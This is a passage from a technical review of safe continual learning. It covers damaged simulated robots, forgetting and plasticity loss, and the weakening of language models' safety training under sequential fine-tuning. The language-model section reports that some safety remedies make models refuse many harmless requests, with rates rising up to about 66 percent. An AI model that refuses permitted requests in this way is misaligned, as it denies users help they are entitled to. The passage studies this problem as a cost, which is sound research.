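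SPIN assumes that every policy's performance follows a smooth curve plus independent noise, and that the system's own actions don't cause the environment to change. Chandak and colleagues prove that when future rewards count almost as much as present ones, the effects of small changes in the environment can add up to a large change in performance. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible total is 100. Changing the transition probabilities by a total of 0.001 in every state could alter a policy's total by as much as 9.9 from one episode to the next. They therefore assume smooth performance directly, and note that this assumption fails when a robot is damaged or faces a completely new task.

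SPIN can't predict a sudden failure that has no earlier warning, for the same reason that the traffic forecast can't predict a random switch. Flipping the signs of past errors can't produce a jump larger than anything in the data, so the bounds can be narrow just before performance collapses. If the data are just noisy, however, the bounds widen and SPIN keeps the existing policy. The July traffic method has no such safeguard, because its ratio uses a single forecast and doesn't account for that forecast's uncertainty. A poor forecast of "no change" leaves the car with its normal risk limit. But SPIN only compares two policies, so if a patient's response to insulin changes and the doctor's original dose becomes dangerous, SPIN will keep that dose until another passes the test.

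## Damaged robots: staying safe without forgetting

A robot that loses a leg has to learn a new way of moving, and once someone repairs the leg, it needs the old way back. If a neural network controls the robot, the old skill may be gone, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The network stores all its skills in the same weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, so learning to move without the leg changes weights that the old skill depends on.

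Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested whether a learner can both avoid forgetting and respect a safety constraint. They compared eight methods on three simulated robots, and no method did well at both on all three robots.

### Three robots and eight methods

The half-cheetah is a two-legged runner with six joints. Its reward at each step is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and each step above 3.21 meters per second has a cost of 1. Its body changes every million steps, in this order: intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact. The four-legged ant follows the same schedule but loses both back legs or both front legs, and its speed limit is 2.62 meters per second.

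The third robot is an arm that turns off a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three tasks, with two million steps for each. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 for a mug lying on its side.

Most of the methods build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that runs its current policy for a while, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and then discards the data. PPO limits how far each update can change the policy. Constrained policy optimization uses a close relative of PPO.

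| Group | Method | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | PPO | Nothing |
| Safe | Constrained policy optimization (CPO) | Looks for updates whose predicted cost is within the limit |
| Safe | PPO-Lag | Puts a price on cost and raises it while the cost is over the limit |
| Safe | CPPO-PID | Also adjusts the price for past excess and for how fast the cost is rising |
| Continual | PPO+EWC | Protects weights that mattered for earlier tasks |
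| Continual | Experience replay | Mixes old observations into each update |
| Safe and continual | Safe EWC | PPO+EWC with the cost subtracted from the reward |
| Safe and continual | CF-EWC | PPO+EWC with less protection for weights linked to high cost |

Coursey and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and measured reward over the last 20 episodes of each task. Forgetting is the drop from that reward to the reward when the task returns. Normalized forgetting divides this drop by the range over which reward had changed. For example, suppose training originally raised a robot's reward by 2,000, and the robot earned 2,000 before losing its leg and 1,500 just after the repair. Its normalized forgetting is 500/2,000, or 0.25. For the arm, they used success rate instead of reward.

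Total cost is the sum of costs during training, divided by the number of visits to a task. The published totals look too small to be counts of steps over the limit. On the intact cheetah, plain PPO totals about 20,000 per visit, or 2 percent of a million steps. But its final reward was about 3.9 per step, and reward can't exceed speed, so its average speed by then was well above the limit. The totals are probably sums of averages that the program recorded at intervals. They are still useful for comparing methods.

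### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After the network has learned task A, EWC saves a copy of the weights, θ*. While the network learns task B, it minimizes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary training loss for the new task. The sum acts like a set of springs, each pulling one weight back toward its saved value. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, sets the stiffness of each spring, and λ scales them all. To estimate Fᵢ, the system replays situations from task A, measures how strongly a small change in weight i would alter the probability of the network's own actions, and averages the square of this sensitivity.

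Suppose a network has two weights, both at 0 after task A. Task B requires them to add up to 2, and its loss is half the squared error of their sum. Task A depends heavily on the first weight and hardly at all on the second.

| Spring stiffness (λF) | First weight | Second weight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No springs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 for both | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 and 0.1 (EWC) | 0.02 | 1.80 | 1.82 |

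Without springs, the network learns task B but damages task A. Equal springs protect task A but prevent the network from learning task B. With EWC, the network gets most of the way to the new target while barely moving the important weight.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on ten Atari games in turn. Without EWC, its combined score stayed below the score for playing a single game at human level. With EWC, it learned several games, though not as well as ten separate networks. They traced part of the gap to F. When they added noise only in directions that should have had no effect according to F, the score still fell, so F underestimated how much some weights mattered. A smaller replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on image tasks but slightly slowed the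 learning of new ones.

Errors in F could be serious for a robot that has to stay safe. Coursey and colleagues estimate F from the last episode of each task. A well-trained robot may not come near its limit in that episode, and then the weights that keep it within the limit get little protection.

The springs also accumulate, and by the last stage of the cheetah's schedule there are seven sets, anchored to different saved weights. If one spring pulls a weight toward 0 and an equally stiff one pulls it toward 2, the weight settles at 1, which may suit neither task.

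### Two ways to add safety

*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) introduced Safe EWC, which trains on the reward r − βC, where C is the cost. The paper set β to 5 by dividing the highest reward by the highest cost, so the cheetah loses 5 points for each step over the speed limit. For the same effort, exceeding the limit yields more reward than obeying it only above about 8.2 meters per second, and plain PPO reached only about 4. A robot that could run at 9 would get more reward by breaking the limit all the time, because the penalty only subtracts from the reward and sets no hard limit.

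The other variant, CF-EWC, changes F instead of the reward, to let the network forget what it did when it was unsafe. When it averages the squared sensitivities, it divides each one by 1 + c, where c is the cost at that moment. A moment of speeding therefore counts half as much as a safe one, and a moment with the mug on its side counts 1/91 as much.

But CF-EWC only makes those weights easier to change. Nothing in its objective favors safer behavior, so if running fast earns the most reward, training will bring back the fast gait. Coursey and colleagues conclude that forgetting unsafe behavior is not enough and suggest using EWC to protect the weights that matter for safety.

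### Results for the walking robots

The table gives the cheetah's results. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds, averaged over the three body conditions.

| Method | Final reward | Normalized forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 ± 559 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
| CPO | 1,536 ± 120 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 ± 335 | 0.284 | 831 ± 453 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 ± 330 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 |
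| PPO+EWC | 2,037 ± 556 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| Experience replay | 505 ± 295 | 0.173 | 667 ± 1,182 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 ± 241 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 ± 610 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 |

Safe EWC had the lowest cost and the second-lowest forgetting, but it earned about a fifth less reward than plain PPO. Replay forgot slightly less, but it had learned too little to forget much.

Safe EWC's lower cost is well supported only for the intact cheetah, where it was 433 ± 138, compared with 832 ± 89 for CPO and 20,007 ± 7,115 for PPO. With the front leg missing, Safe EWC's cost was 359 ± 613 and CPO's was 39 ± 39. Because costs can't be negative, a spread that large means that one of Safe EWC's five runs had at least two thirds of the total. With the back leg missing, Safe EWC's cost was 387 ± 607 and CPO's was 615 ± 201, and these results are also too uncertain to rank the two methods.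 The 2025 study found the opposite ranking for the missing front leg, with a cost of 17 for Safe EWC and 630 for CPO. The two studies used somewhat different settings, but because the ranking reversed, it doesn't reliably show which method is safer on a damaged robot.

The evidence that CPO forgets more than Safe EWC is stronger, because CPO lost more reward in all three conditions. But CPO used a different underlying algorithm and a network with four times as many units per layer, so the safety mechanism may not be the cause. The difference between Safe EWC and the other two safe methods is much less certain. When the cheetah got its missing leg back, Safe EWC's reward was 363 ± 204 below its earlier level, compared with 273 ± 238 for CPPO-PID and 284 ± 220 for PPO-Lag, neither of which has protection against forgetting. The normalized figures have no reported spread.

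It is also unclear how much EWC contributes. Adding it to plain PPO left normalized forgetting unchanged at 0.242, and the average drop before normalization barely changed, from 660 points to 649. Normalized forgetting fell to 0.180 only with the cost penalty. Coursey and colleagues suggested in 2025 that Safe EWC may forget less because it settles on a slower, more stable gait. Running PPO with the same penalty but no EWC would test this, but neither study does so.

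The ant gives Safe EWC its best result:

| Method | Final reward | Normalized forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,282 ± 414 | 0.022 | 9,181 ± 3,031 |
| CPO | 2,709 ± 118 | 0.303 | 886 ± 86 |
| PPO-Lag | 2,676 ± 95 | 0.001 | 1,010 ± 369 |
| CPPO-PID | 2,689 ± 93 | 0.013 | 801 ± 83 |
| PPO+EWC | 3,645 ± 332 | 0.008 | 11,062 ± 2,273 |
| Safe EWC | 2,690 ± 72 | 0.051 | 312 ± 66 |
| CF-EWC | 3,740 ± 266 | 0.006 | 11,209 ± 1,457 |

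In every body condition, Safe EWC has about a third of CPO's cost and nearly the same final reward, but part of this advantage comes from slow learning. In the 2025 study, CPO learned to walk much sooner, while for the first four to five million steps the ant under Safe EWC moved too slowly to break the limit. Slow learning also explains the low forgetting figures. Most methods were still improving late in the run, so the ant often did better when it returned to a task than when it had left it.

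### The arm and the mug

| Method | Success rate | Normalized forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% ± 17 | 0.440 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
| CPO | 85% ± 24 | 0.560 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% ± 22 | 0.025 | 55,758 ± 97,359 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% ± 2 | −0.618 | 18,057 ± 20,716 |
| PPO+EWC | 88% ± 17 | 0.366 | 130,253 ± 207,225 |
| Safe EWC | 14% ± 24 | 0.070 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |
| CF-EWC | 79% ± 19 | 0.510 | 126,259 ± 251,985 |

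Here the ± also includes differences between the three tasks, and for cost it is often larger than the average. The gap between 14 and 85 percent success is much clearer than the differences in cost. Safe EWC almost never closed the faucet or the drawer, so its low forgetting means little. CPPO-PID's negative score comes from dividing one tiny number by another.

The button task doesn't fit Coursey and colleagues' explanation that the low success comes from a conflict between safety and performance. Plain PPO pushed the button every time with a total cost of 4,296 ± 6,958, while Safe EWC succeeded 39 percent of the time with a cost of 42,172 ± 30,739. An arm that has learned to reach the button can apparently pass the mug without hitting it, so learning the task well may also keep the mug upright.

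The size of the penalty is a more likely cause. Safe EWC kept β = 5 for the arm, although the maximum cost rose from 1 to 90. A mug on its side therefore takes 450 points off the reward at every step, ninety times the penalty for a speeding cheetah. The arm may learn to avoid the mug, and so the target behind it, before it learns how to get any reward.

The safe methods' limit may also have been too strict. Coursey and colleagues kept the cheetah's limit of 25 because a tilt of 25 degrees seemed acceptable. But they defined the limit as a cap on the total cost over an episode of 500 steps, which, ignoring discounting, allows an average tilt of only 0.05 degrees. This could explain why PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID learned so little, although CPO learned the tasks with the same limit.

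### Violations when the task changes

The rule about the mug never changed, yet CPO's violations rose sharply both times the arm switched from the faucet to the button. Coursey and colleagues interpret this as forgetting the safety constraint. But CPO may have had nothing to forget at the first switch, because it had learned movements that kept the mug upright on the way to a faucet, and the way to the button was new. The second rise is better evidence of forgetting, because by then the arm had practiced the button task for two million steps.

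Safe EWC had no such bursts in this test, but an arm that seldom completes its task also has fewer chances to hit the mug. Across the benchmark, all the methods had more violations at the start of a task. They learn about violations from experience, so they can't adapt until after the first trials following a change, as with the quadcopter's first flight.

### A penalty that changes nothing

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding β times the cost directly to the cheetah's training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. This gave a reward of 2,036.6 ± 555.9, forgetting of 0.242 and a cost of 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4. These figures are identical to those for PPO+EWC, which has no cost penalty. They suggest the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms, but even a weak penalty should change some digits over eight million steps.

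The figures probably match because the added term doesn't depend on the weights. Training adjusts each weight using the derivative of the loss. The cost of a batch of past steps is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss leaves the derivative unchanged. For example, if the loss is (θ − 3)² and the batch had a cost of 40, adding 5 · 40 gives (θ − 3)² + 200, which is still smallest at θ = 3. With the same seeds, the two versions would then train identically. A copying error in the table would also produce the match. Either way, the test doesn't show that a penalty in the loss is weaker than one in the reward.

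Subtracting the cost from the reward works because PPO multiplies each action's result by a term based on the probability of choosing that action, which depends on the weights. An action that led to speeding gets a worse result, so training makes it less likely. PPO-Lag puts its cost penalty in the loss and still reduces violations because it multiplies the cost by the same kind of term.

### What the benchmark assumes

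The learner knows when each task ends, which EWC requires to decide when to save the weights and estimate F. If a fault detector caught the damage late, EWC would save weights that had already begun to adapt to the broken robot. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had their system infer which Atari game it was playing, and telling it the game improved the score only modestly. But Atari games look very different from one another, whereas a worn joint looks much like a good one, and there is no clear moment when it changes.

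A simpler method is also possible when changes are announced. EWC already stores a copy of the network for every task. If the robot also knows which condition has returned, it could load the matching copy and forget nothing. The benchmark doesn't include this method for comparison. A single shared network could still be better if skills carry over between tasks, as they did for the ant.

All the limits apply only on average. For the cheetah, the safe methods aim for an average of no more than 25 steps over the limit per episode. Coursey and colleagues leave open how to handle limits that a system must never break, as in controlling a rocket engine.

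Replay depends on storage. The benchmark's version keeps five million past steps and draws half of each training batch from them. It ran out of memory on the ant and the arm, which Coursey and colleagues blame on the larger number of sensor readings. But five million steps of the ant's data, at about 220 numbers per step, take up only about 4 gigabytes, and the computer had 256. The program may have kept many copies, for example one for each parallel simulation. Storage is a real problem for a robot with a camera, since five million grayscale images of 84 by 84 pixels need about 35 gigabytes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that the memory for replay grows with the number of tasks. EWC's memory also grows unless it merges the penalties from different tasks, but only by two numbers per weight for each task.

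Replay also suits PPO badly, because PPO is designed to learn from data collected by its current policy, and replayed data come from earlier policies. Replay's poor reward on the cheetah therefore doesn't show that it would fail with algorithms made to learn from old data.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found it in agents that cycled through a series of Atari games. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of equally difficult image tasks, each with two kinds of object to tell apart. The networks got up to 88 percent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

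They also trained a simulated ant with PPO and changed the floor's friction every two million steps. The ant did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they hardly responded to any input. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that units stay dormant because they get almost no training signal, so their weights stop changing.

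Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing a few of the least-used units with fresh random ones. In one of their networks, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't disturb the network at first, and it can't be replaced until it has had time to become useful. With this method and a mild pull of all weights toward zero, the ant kept adapting.

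In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for the ant. PPO chooses each movement by adding random noise of size σ to the network's output, and σ tends to shrink during training. They prove that, under certain conditions, the training signal then grows at least as fast as 1/σ, and the curvature of the loss at least as fast as 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the curvature rises a hundredfold, and a previously safe step size can overshoot badly.

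They repeated the ant experiment with 100 seeds. They gave plain PPO the same σ over time as a run that pulled all weights toward zero, and it did about as well as that run with no other protection. When they switched the noise off and compared the final policies, continual backpropagation got 20 percent less reward than either of these. Its apparent advantage in the original study may therefore have come from its effect on σ. This explanation applies to PPO with this kind of noise and can't account for the results on the image tasks, which involve no exploration.

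Other recent findings also suggest that plasticity loss has more than one cause. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes part of the loss in reinforcement learning to a weakening training signal, whereas Grieco and colleagues find a growing one. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) reports that how often units are active correlates with plasticity across methods and types of network. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) found that noise in a robot's sensors and movements can speed up plasticity loss on hard tasks and slow it down on easy ones.

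Larger networks resist plasticity loss for longer. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn and regularly tested how fast a copy could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually got slower at it, but a model ten times as large lasted about 6.7 times as long. The three smaller models they trained on a constant mixture of the languages also slowed down. Dormant units, growing weights and poorly working attention each accompanied the loss in some models but not all.

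Coursey and colleagues' benchmark may be too short to reveal this problem. Their ant trained for eight million steps, and most methods reached their best results only near the end. A robot that keeps learning for years would need to retain both its old skills and its ability to learn, and a remedy for one can harm the other. For example, continual backpropagation scores a unit by its activity over roughly the last hundred steps. A unit that the ant needs only when it has lost its front legs may score low while all four legs work, and could then be replaced.

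Restoring σ helps a damaged robot adapt, but the large random movements it causes may themselves be unsafe. Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach targets, locked its first joint and continued training. Resetting σ to its starting value helped the arm adapt much faster. The resulting policy also did better on a real arm, with an average score of 0.045 over 50 targets, compared with about −0.01 without the reset. All the practice with large random movements took place in simulation. A robot that had to relearn on the spot would make those movements just after the damage, when it has the least evidence about which of them are safe.

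## Language models: keeping safety training through repeated updates

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. They or their customers often fine-tune the model afterward, training it further on examples of a particular job. Each new job changes the objective function, but the safety behavior should persist, like the rule about the mug in Coursey and colleagues' benchmark. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that fine-tuning weakens this behavior even when all the new training data are harmless, and later updates often weaken it further.

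### Why harmless data weaken safety

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the example answers more probable. For a prompt x and an answer y, the loss is −log p(y | x), averaged over the new examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) points out that this loss has no term for safety. The model also uses the same weights to write summaries and to refuse requests, so learning one can disturb the other, as with the damaged robots' gaits.

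A loss rises fastest in the direction of its gradient, so training takes small steps against the gradient g of the new task's loss. If s is the gradient of the loss on safety examples, a step of size η changes the safety loss by about −η(g·s). For example, in a model with two weights, if g = (1, 0) and s = (−0.6, 0.8), then g·s = −0.6 and the step raises the safety loss by about 0.6η. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't calculate s, so it can't detect this increase.

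Safety training also seems to be shallow. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites evidence that it mainly affects the first few words of a response and a small share of the weights. Further training can then pull the model back toward what it learned in pre-training, the much larger first stage of training, which uses general text.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found signs of this pull. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on different fifths of a harmless set of instructions. The model gave unsafe answers to 2.1 percent of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, 5.8 percent after training on examples with middling gradients, and 18.4 percent after training on those with the largest gradients. Training on the large-gradient examples also moved its outputs closer to those of the pre-trained model. Many of these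 examples were classification tasks or questions with very short answers, averaging about 12 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas the model tends to write at length.

### From one update to several

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models for one pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions. On 330 harmful test requests, the share of answers with the worst harm rating rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. A second harmless dataset had a similar but smaller effect.

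Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured what happens over several updates. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to write code, summarize German texts and answer science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders, with 5,000 examples per task. Before the first update and after each one, they sent the models 240 harmful requests, and another model judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

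| Order of tasks | Mistral (52.1 at the start) | Llama (5.8 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2 → 72.5 → 76.2 | 30.4 → 30.4 → 43.3 |
| Science, summaries, code | 65.4 → 72.9 → 57.9 | 10.4 → 22.1 → 19.6 |
| Summaries, code, science | 68.3 → 66.2 → 74.6 | 28.7 → 30.4 → 52.1 |
| Code, science, summaries | 59.2 → 75.0 → 73.8 | 30.4 → 34.6 → 33.8 |
| Summaries, science, code | 68.3 → 75.8 → 67.1 | 28.7 → 38.8 → 24.6 |
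| Science, code, summaries | 65.4 → 62.5 → 62.5 | 10.4 → 22.1 → 27.9 |

Every sequence ended above its starting rate, but an update's effect depended heavily on its place in the order. The science update raised Llama's rate by less than 5 points when it came first, and by 13 and 22 points when it came last. Testing that update on a fresh model would therefore have badly underestimated its effect on a model that had already learned the other two tasks.

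Putting the code task last lowered the rate in all four cases, but not necessarily because the models refused more. In a separate test on three of the orders, Mistral refused about 72 percent of harmful prompts at the start and 15 percent after the last update, so some of its harmless answers may just have been poor answers.

The models learned their tasks well and forgot little. Mistral's code score rose from 9.8 to about 54 out of 100, and on average the earlier tasks lost no more than 2.3 points by the end. Testing only the tasks would therefore have missed the damage to safety. This damage also occurred when the tasks weren't varied. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split the code data into three successive updates, harmful answers rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama, although these sequences used only a third as much data.

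In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) followed Llama-2-7B-Chat through training on five subjects. Their safety score averages the model's results for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. Their own method, also called SafeAnchor, combines several of the remedies below.

| Training | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
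| Ordinary | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| With 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

After the first three subjects, the average task score had risen from 38.2 to 62.7 with ordinary training, 60.9 with safety examples and 61.4 with SafeAnchor.

The differences between the methods' scores are more trustworthy than the scores themselves. An average of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74, even if the other two scores are perfect. The fine-tuned models in Bach and colleagues' study scored only about 40 on a truthfulness test of the same name. The models differ, and the scoring may too, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about whether the published figures are the average that Guo and colleagues define.

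### Mixing in retained safety examples

The most direct remedy is to put safety back into the objective by keeping some harmful requests with suitable refusals and training on them during each update. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca. Adding 250 safety examples cut the rate of harmful answers from 31.8 percent to 21.8 percent. The rate was 19.7 percent with 500 examples and 22.1 percent with 1,000, so the last doubling didn't help.

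Later methods get more from a similar number of safety examples. Alssum and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then a single update, keeping safety examples equal to 5 percent of the new data. Their best all-round method also stores the safety-trained model's logits (its scores for every possible next token) on these examples and penalizes the new model for departing from them. With 250 examples and a math task, this method produced 0.5 percent harmful answers, compared with 66.0 percent under ordinary fine-tuning, but math accuracy was 22.0 percent instead of 24.8. With 500 examples and a coding task, harmful answers were 0.5 percent instead of 46.4, and the coding score was 18.9 instead of 20.7.

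Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 500 examples throughout each sequence: 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests paired with helpful answers. They compared training on the stored answers, matching the original model's logits, and doing both. The table gives averages over three task orders. "Refused" is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model turned down.

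| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: refused | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 52.1 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| No safety examples | 69.6 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 3.5 |
| Stored answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 24.9 |
| Original logits | 46.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 10.5 |

Training on stored answers made both models far safer than at the start, but much less useful for innocent questions on sensitive subjects. On a harder set of harmless requests, Mistral's refusals rose from 13.0 to 66.4 percent. Matching the original logits mostly avoided this problem, but it preserves the original model's faults along with its strengths. It therefore suits Llama, which started out fairly safe, much better than Mistral, which answered half of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. Scores on the three tasks were similar under every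 method.

The mixture of examples also matters. With 250 refusals and 250 helpful answers, Mistral's refusal rate on the harder harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, but its rate of harmful answers rose by 1 to 6 points. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this on only two task orders.

Stored answers worked well here, whereas Guo and colleagues' 10 percent of safety examples, also about 500 per update, only slowed the decline. This is probably due in part to weighting. In a simple mixture, a safety example counts about as much as any other. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado average the safety loss separately and add it to the task loss with equal weight, so in a batch of 15 task examples and one safety example, the safety example counts as much as the other 15 together.

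Five hundred short texts take up almost no space, but their logits can take up a lot. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so if the answers average 200 tokens, the logits for 500 examples take up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A developer can avoid storing them by keeping the original model and recalculating them when needed, but this takes more computing time.

### Limiting what an update can change

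Safety examples can also restrict the updates without serving as training targets. In the example with two weights, the task gradient (1, 0) conflicts with the safety gradient (−0.6, 0.8). Removing the conflicting part leaves

(1, 0) + 0.6 · (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

A small step against this new gradient still improves task performance but leaves the safety loss almost unchanged. Alssum and colleagues tested A-GEM, which makes this correction whenever the two gradients conflict. Harmful answers stayed below 2 percent on all three tasks, and the largest drop in task performance was 2.2 points, on math.

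SafeAnchor uses 500 safety examples to estimate in advance which combinations of weights, or directions, most affect the model's safe answers. By this estimate, about eight directions per layer account for 90 percent of the effect. SafeAnchor then removes those directions from every task update. In Guo and colleagues' tests, strict removal raised the safety score after three subjects from 43.6 to 79.6 but lowered task scores by 4.4 points. Letting part of the update through in layers that matter less for safety reduced that loss to 1.9 points. It also raised the safety score to 82.4, which is surprising because it blocks less of the update.

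The full method adds a repair step and a penalty for changed outputs, and takes about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. It also estimates the directions again after each update. Skipping this lowers the score from 85.2 to 80.1. With 100 safety examples instead of 500, the full method scored 83.1.

Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to individual weights, gave less reliable protection. In Guo and colleagues' sequence, it raised the final safety score only from 43.6 to 52.1. Alssum and colleagues used it to protect safety directly, but harmful answers still reached 44.8 percent after the math update. They were down to 8.7 percent after the coding update, but the coding score fell from 20.7 to 8.5.

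A developer can also correct an update after training. SafeLoRA compares the weights before and after the original safety training and uses the difference to filter later changes. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it without further training. It cut Llama's harmful answers from 38.3 to 20.3 percent but raised its refusals of the harder harmless requests from 11.1 to 43.7 percent. At the same setting, Mistral gave slightly more harmful answers than with no correction. A stricter setting brought Mistral's harmful answers back to about their starting rate in the one order they tried, and they didn't measure task performance.

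They also examined whether an internal measurement could replace tests of behavior. The measurement was the "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. Of two training methods, the one that better preserved this direction produced the less safe Mistral model. Matching the original logits kept the direction almost intact, with a similarity of 0.98 to the original, but the model still gave harmful answers 46.7 percent of the time. Training on stored answers changed the direction much more, to a similarity of 0.72, and reduced harmful answers to 1 percent.

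Bach and colleagues' remedy doesn't require keeping any safety examples. In each batch, it trains only on the 20% of new examples whose gradients are closest to the median. They tested it on three models, each trained on general instructions, school math, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. The table shows results averaged over the stages of training and three runs.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
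|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, ordinary training | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Harmful answers, random fifth | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Harmful answers, elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Harmful answers, middling gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Task accuracy, ordinary training | 59.1% | 46.5% | 54.2% |
| Task accuracy, middling gradients | 60.9% | 46.4% | 58.1% |

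Some of the benefit comes from training on less data, since training on a random fifth of the data also helped. Filtering took 1.5 times as long as ordinary training because the system had to calculate a gradient for each candidate example. Averaging over the stages hides how safe the last version was, which is the one a developer would release.

### Testing and returning to an earlier version

In all these studies, the weights change during training and stay fixed while the model answers. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo worked the same way in 2023. It trained the model on a customer's data and then offered the result as a new model. The developer can therefore test each version before anyone uses it, whereas ETSafeOpt's quadcopter had to fly under the new conditions to detect the change. A model that changed its weights during use could become less safe between tests.

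Qi and colleagues recommend testing models after fine-tuning and not releasing those that fail. SafeAnchor instead tries to repair models that fail. After each update, it sends the model 200 harmful requests, and if the refusal rate has fallen more than 5 percent below the original, it trains the model for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety and task examples. Three of 15 updates required this repair. Each repair took about five minutes, raised the safety score by 2.7 points on average and lowered the task score by 0.3 points. Using four times as many repair steps raised the safety score by only another 0.3 points and lowered the task score by 1.4 points.

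However, the repair figures don't match the main results. Guo and colleagues report that every repair brought the score back above 86.8, which is 95 percent of 91.4. If the other runs never fell below that level, the average after the code update can't be 85.2. The method defines the threshold by the refusal rate, but the repair figures apply it to the safety score, so the repair figures and the main results may not measure the same thing.

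Comparing each version with the original is still the right choice. Under SafeAnchor, the safety score fell by nearly 11 percent over five updates, but no single update lowered it by more than about 3 percent. Every update would therefore have passed a test that allowed a 5 percent drop from the previous version.

If repair fails, the developer can go back to the last version that passed. This is a better backup than the quadcopter's because the old weights still produce the behavior that the developer tested. Storing old versions takes little space when, as in these sequences, each update trains only a small add-on to the network. SafeAnchor's add-on for Llama-2-7B has about 17 million weights and takes up 34 megabytes, compared with over 13 gigabytes for the whole model.

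None of these studies measured how many updates such a rule would reject, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results allow an estimate. Suppose a developer rejects any update that leaves the rate of harmful answers more than 5 percentage points above the original model's, then trains on the next task from the last accepted version. The developer would accept only the science update for Llama, whatever the order of the tasks, and none of the three updates for Mistral. The science update would pass narrowly, since it raised Llama's harmful answers from 14 to 25 out of 240, an increase of about 4.6 points, which is less than two standard errors.

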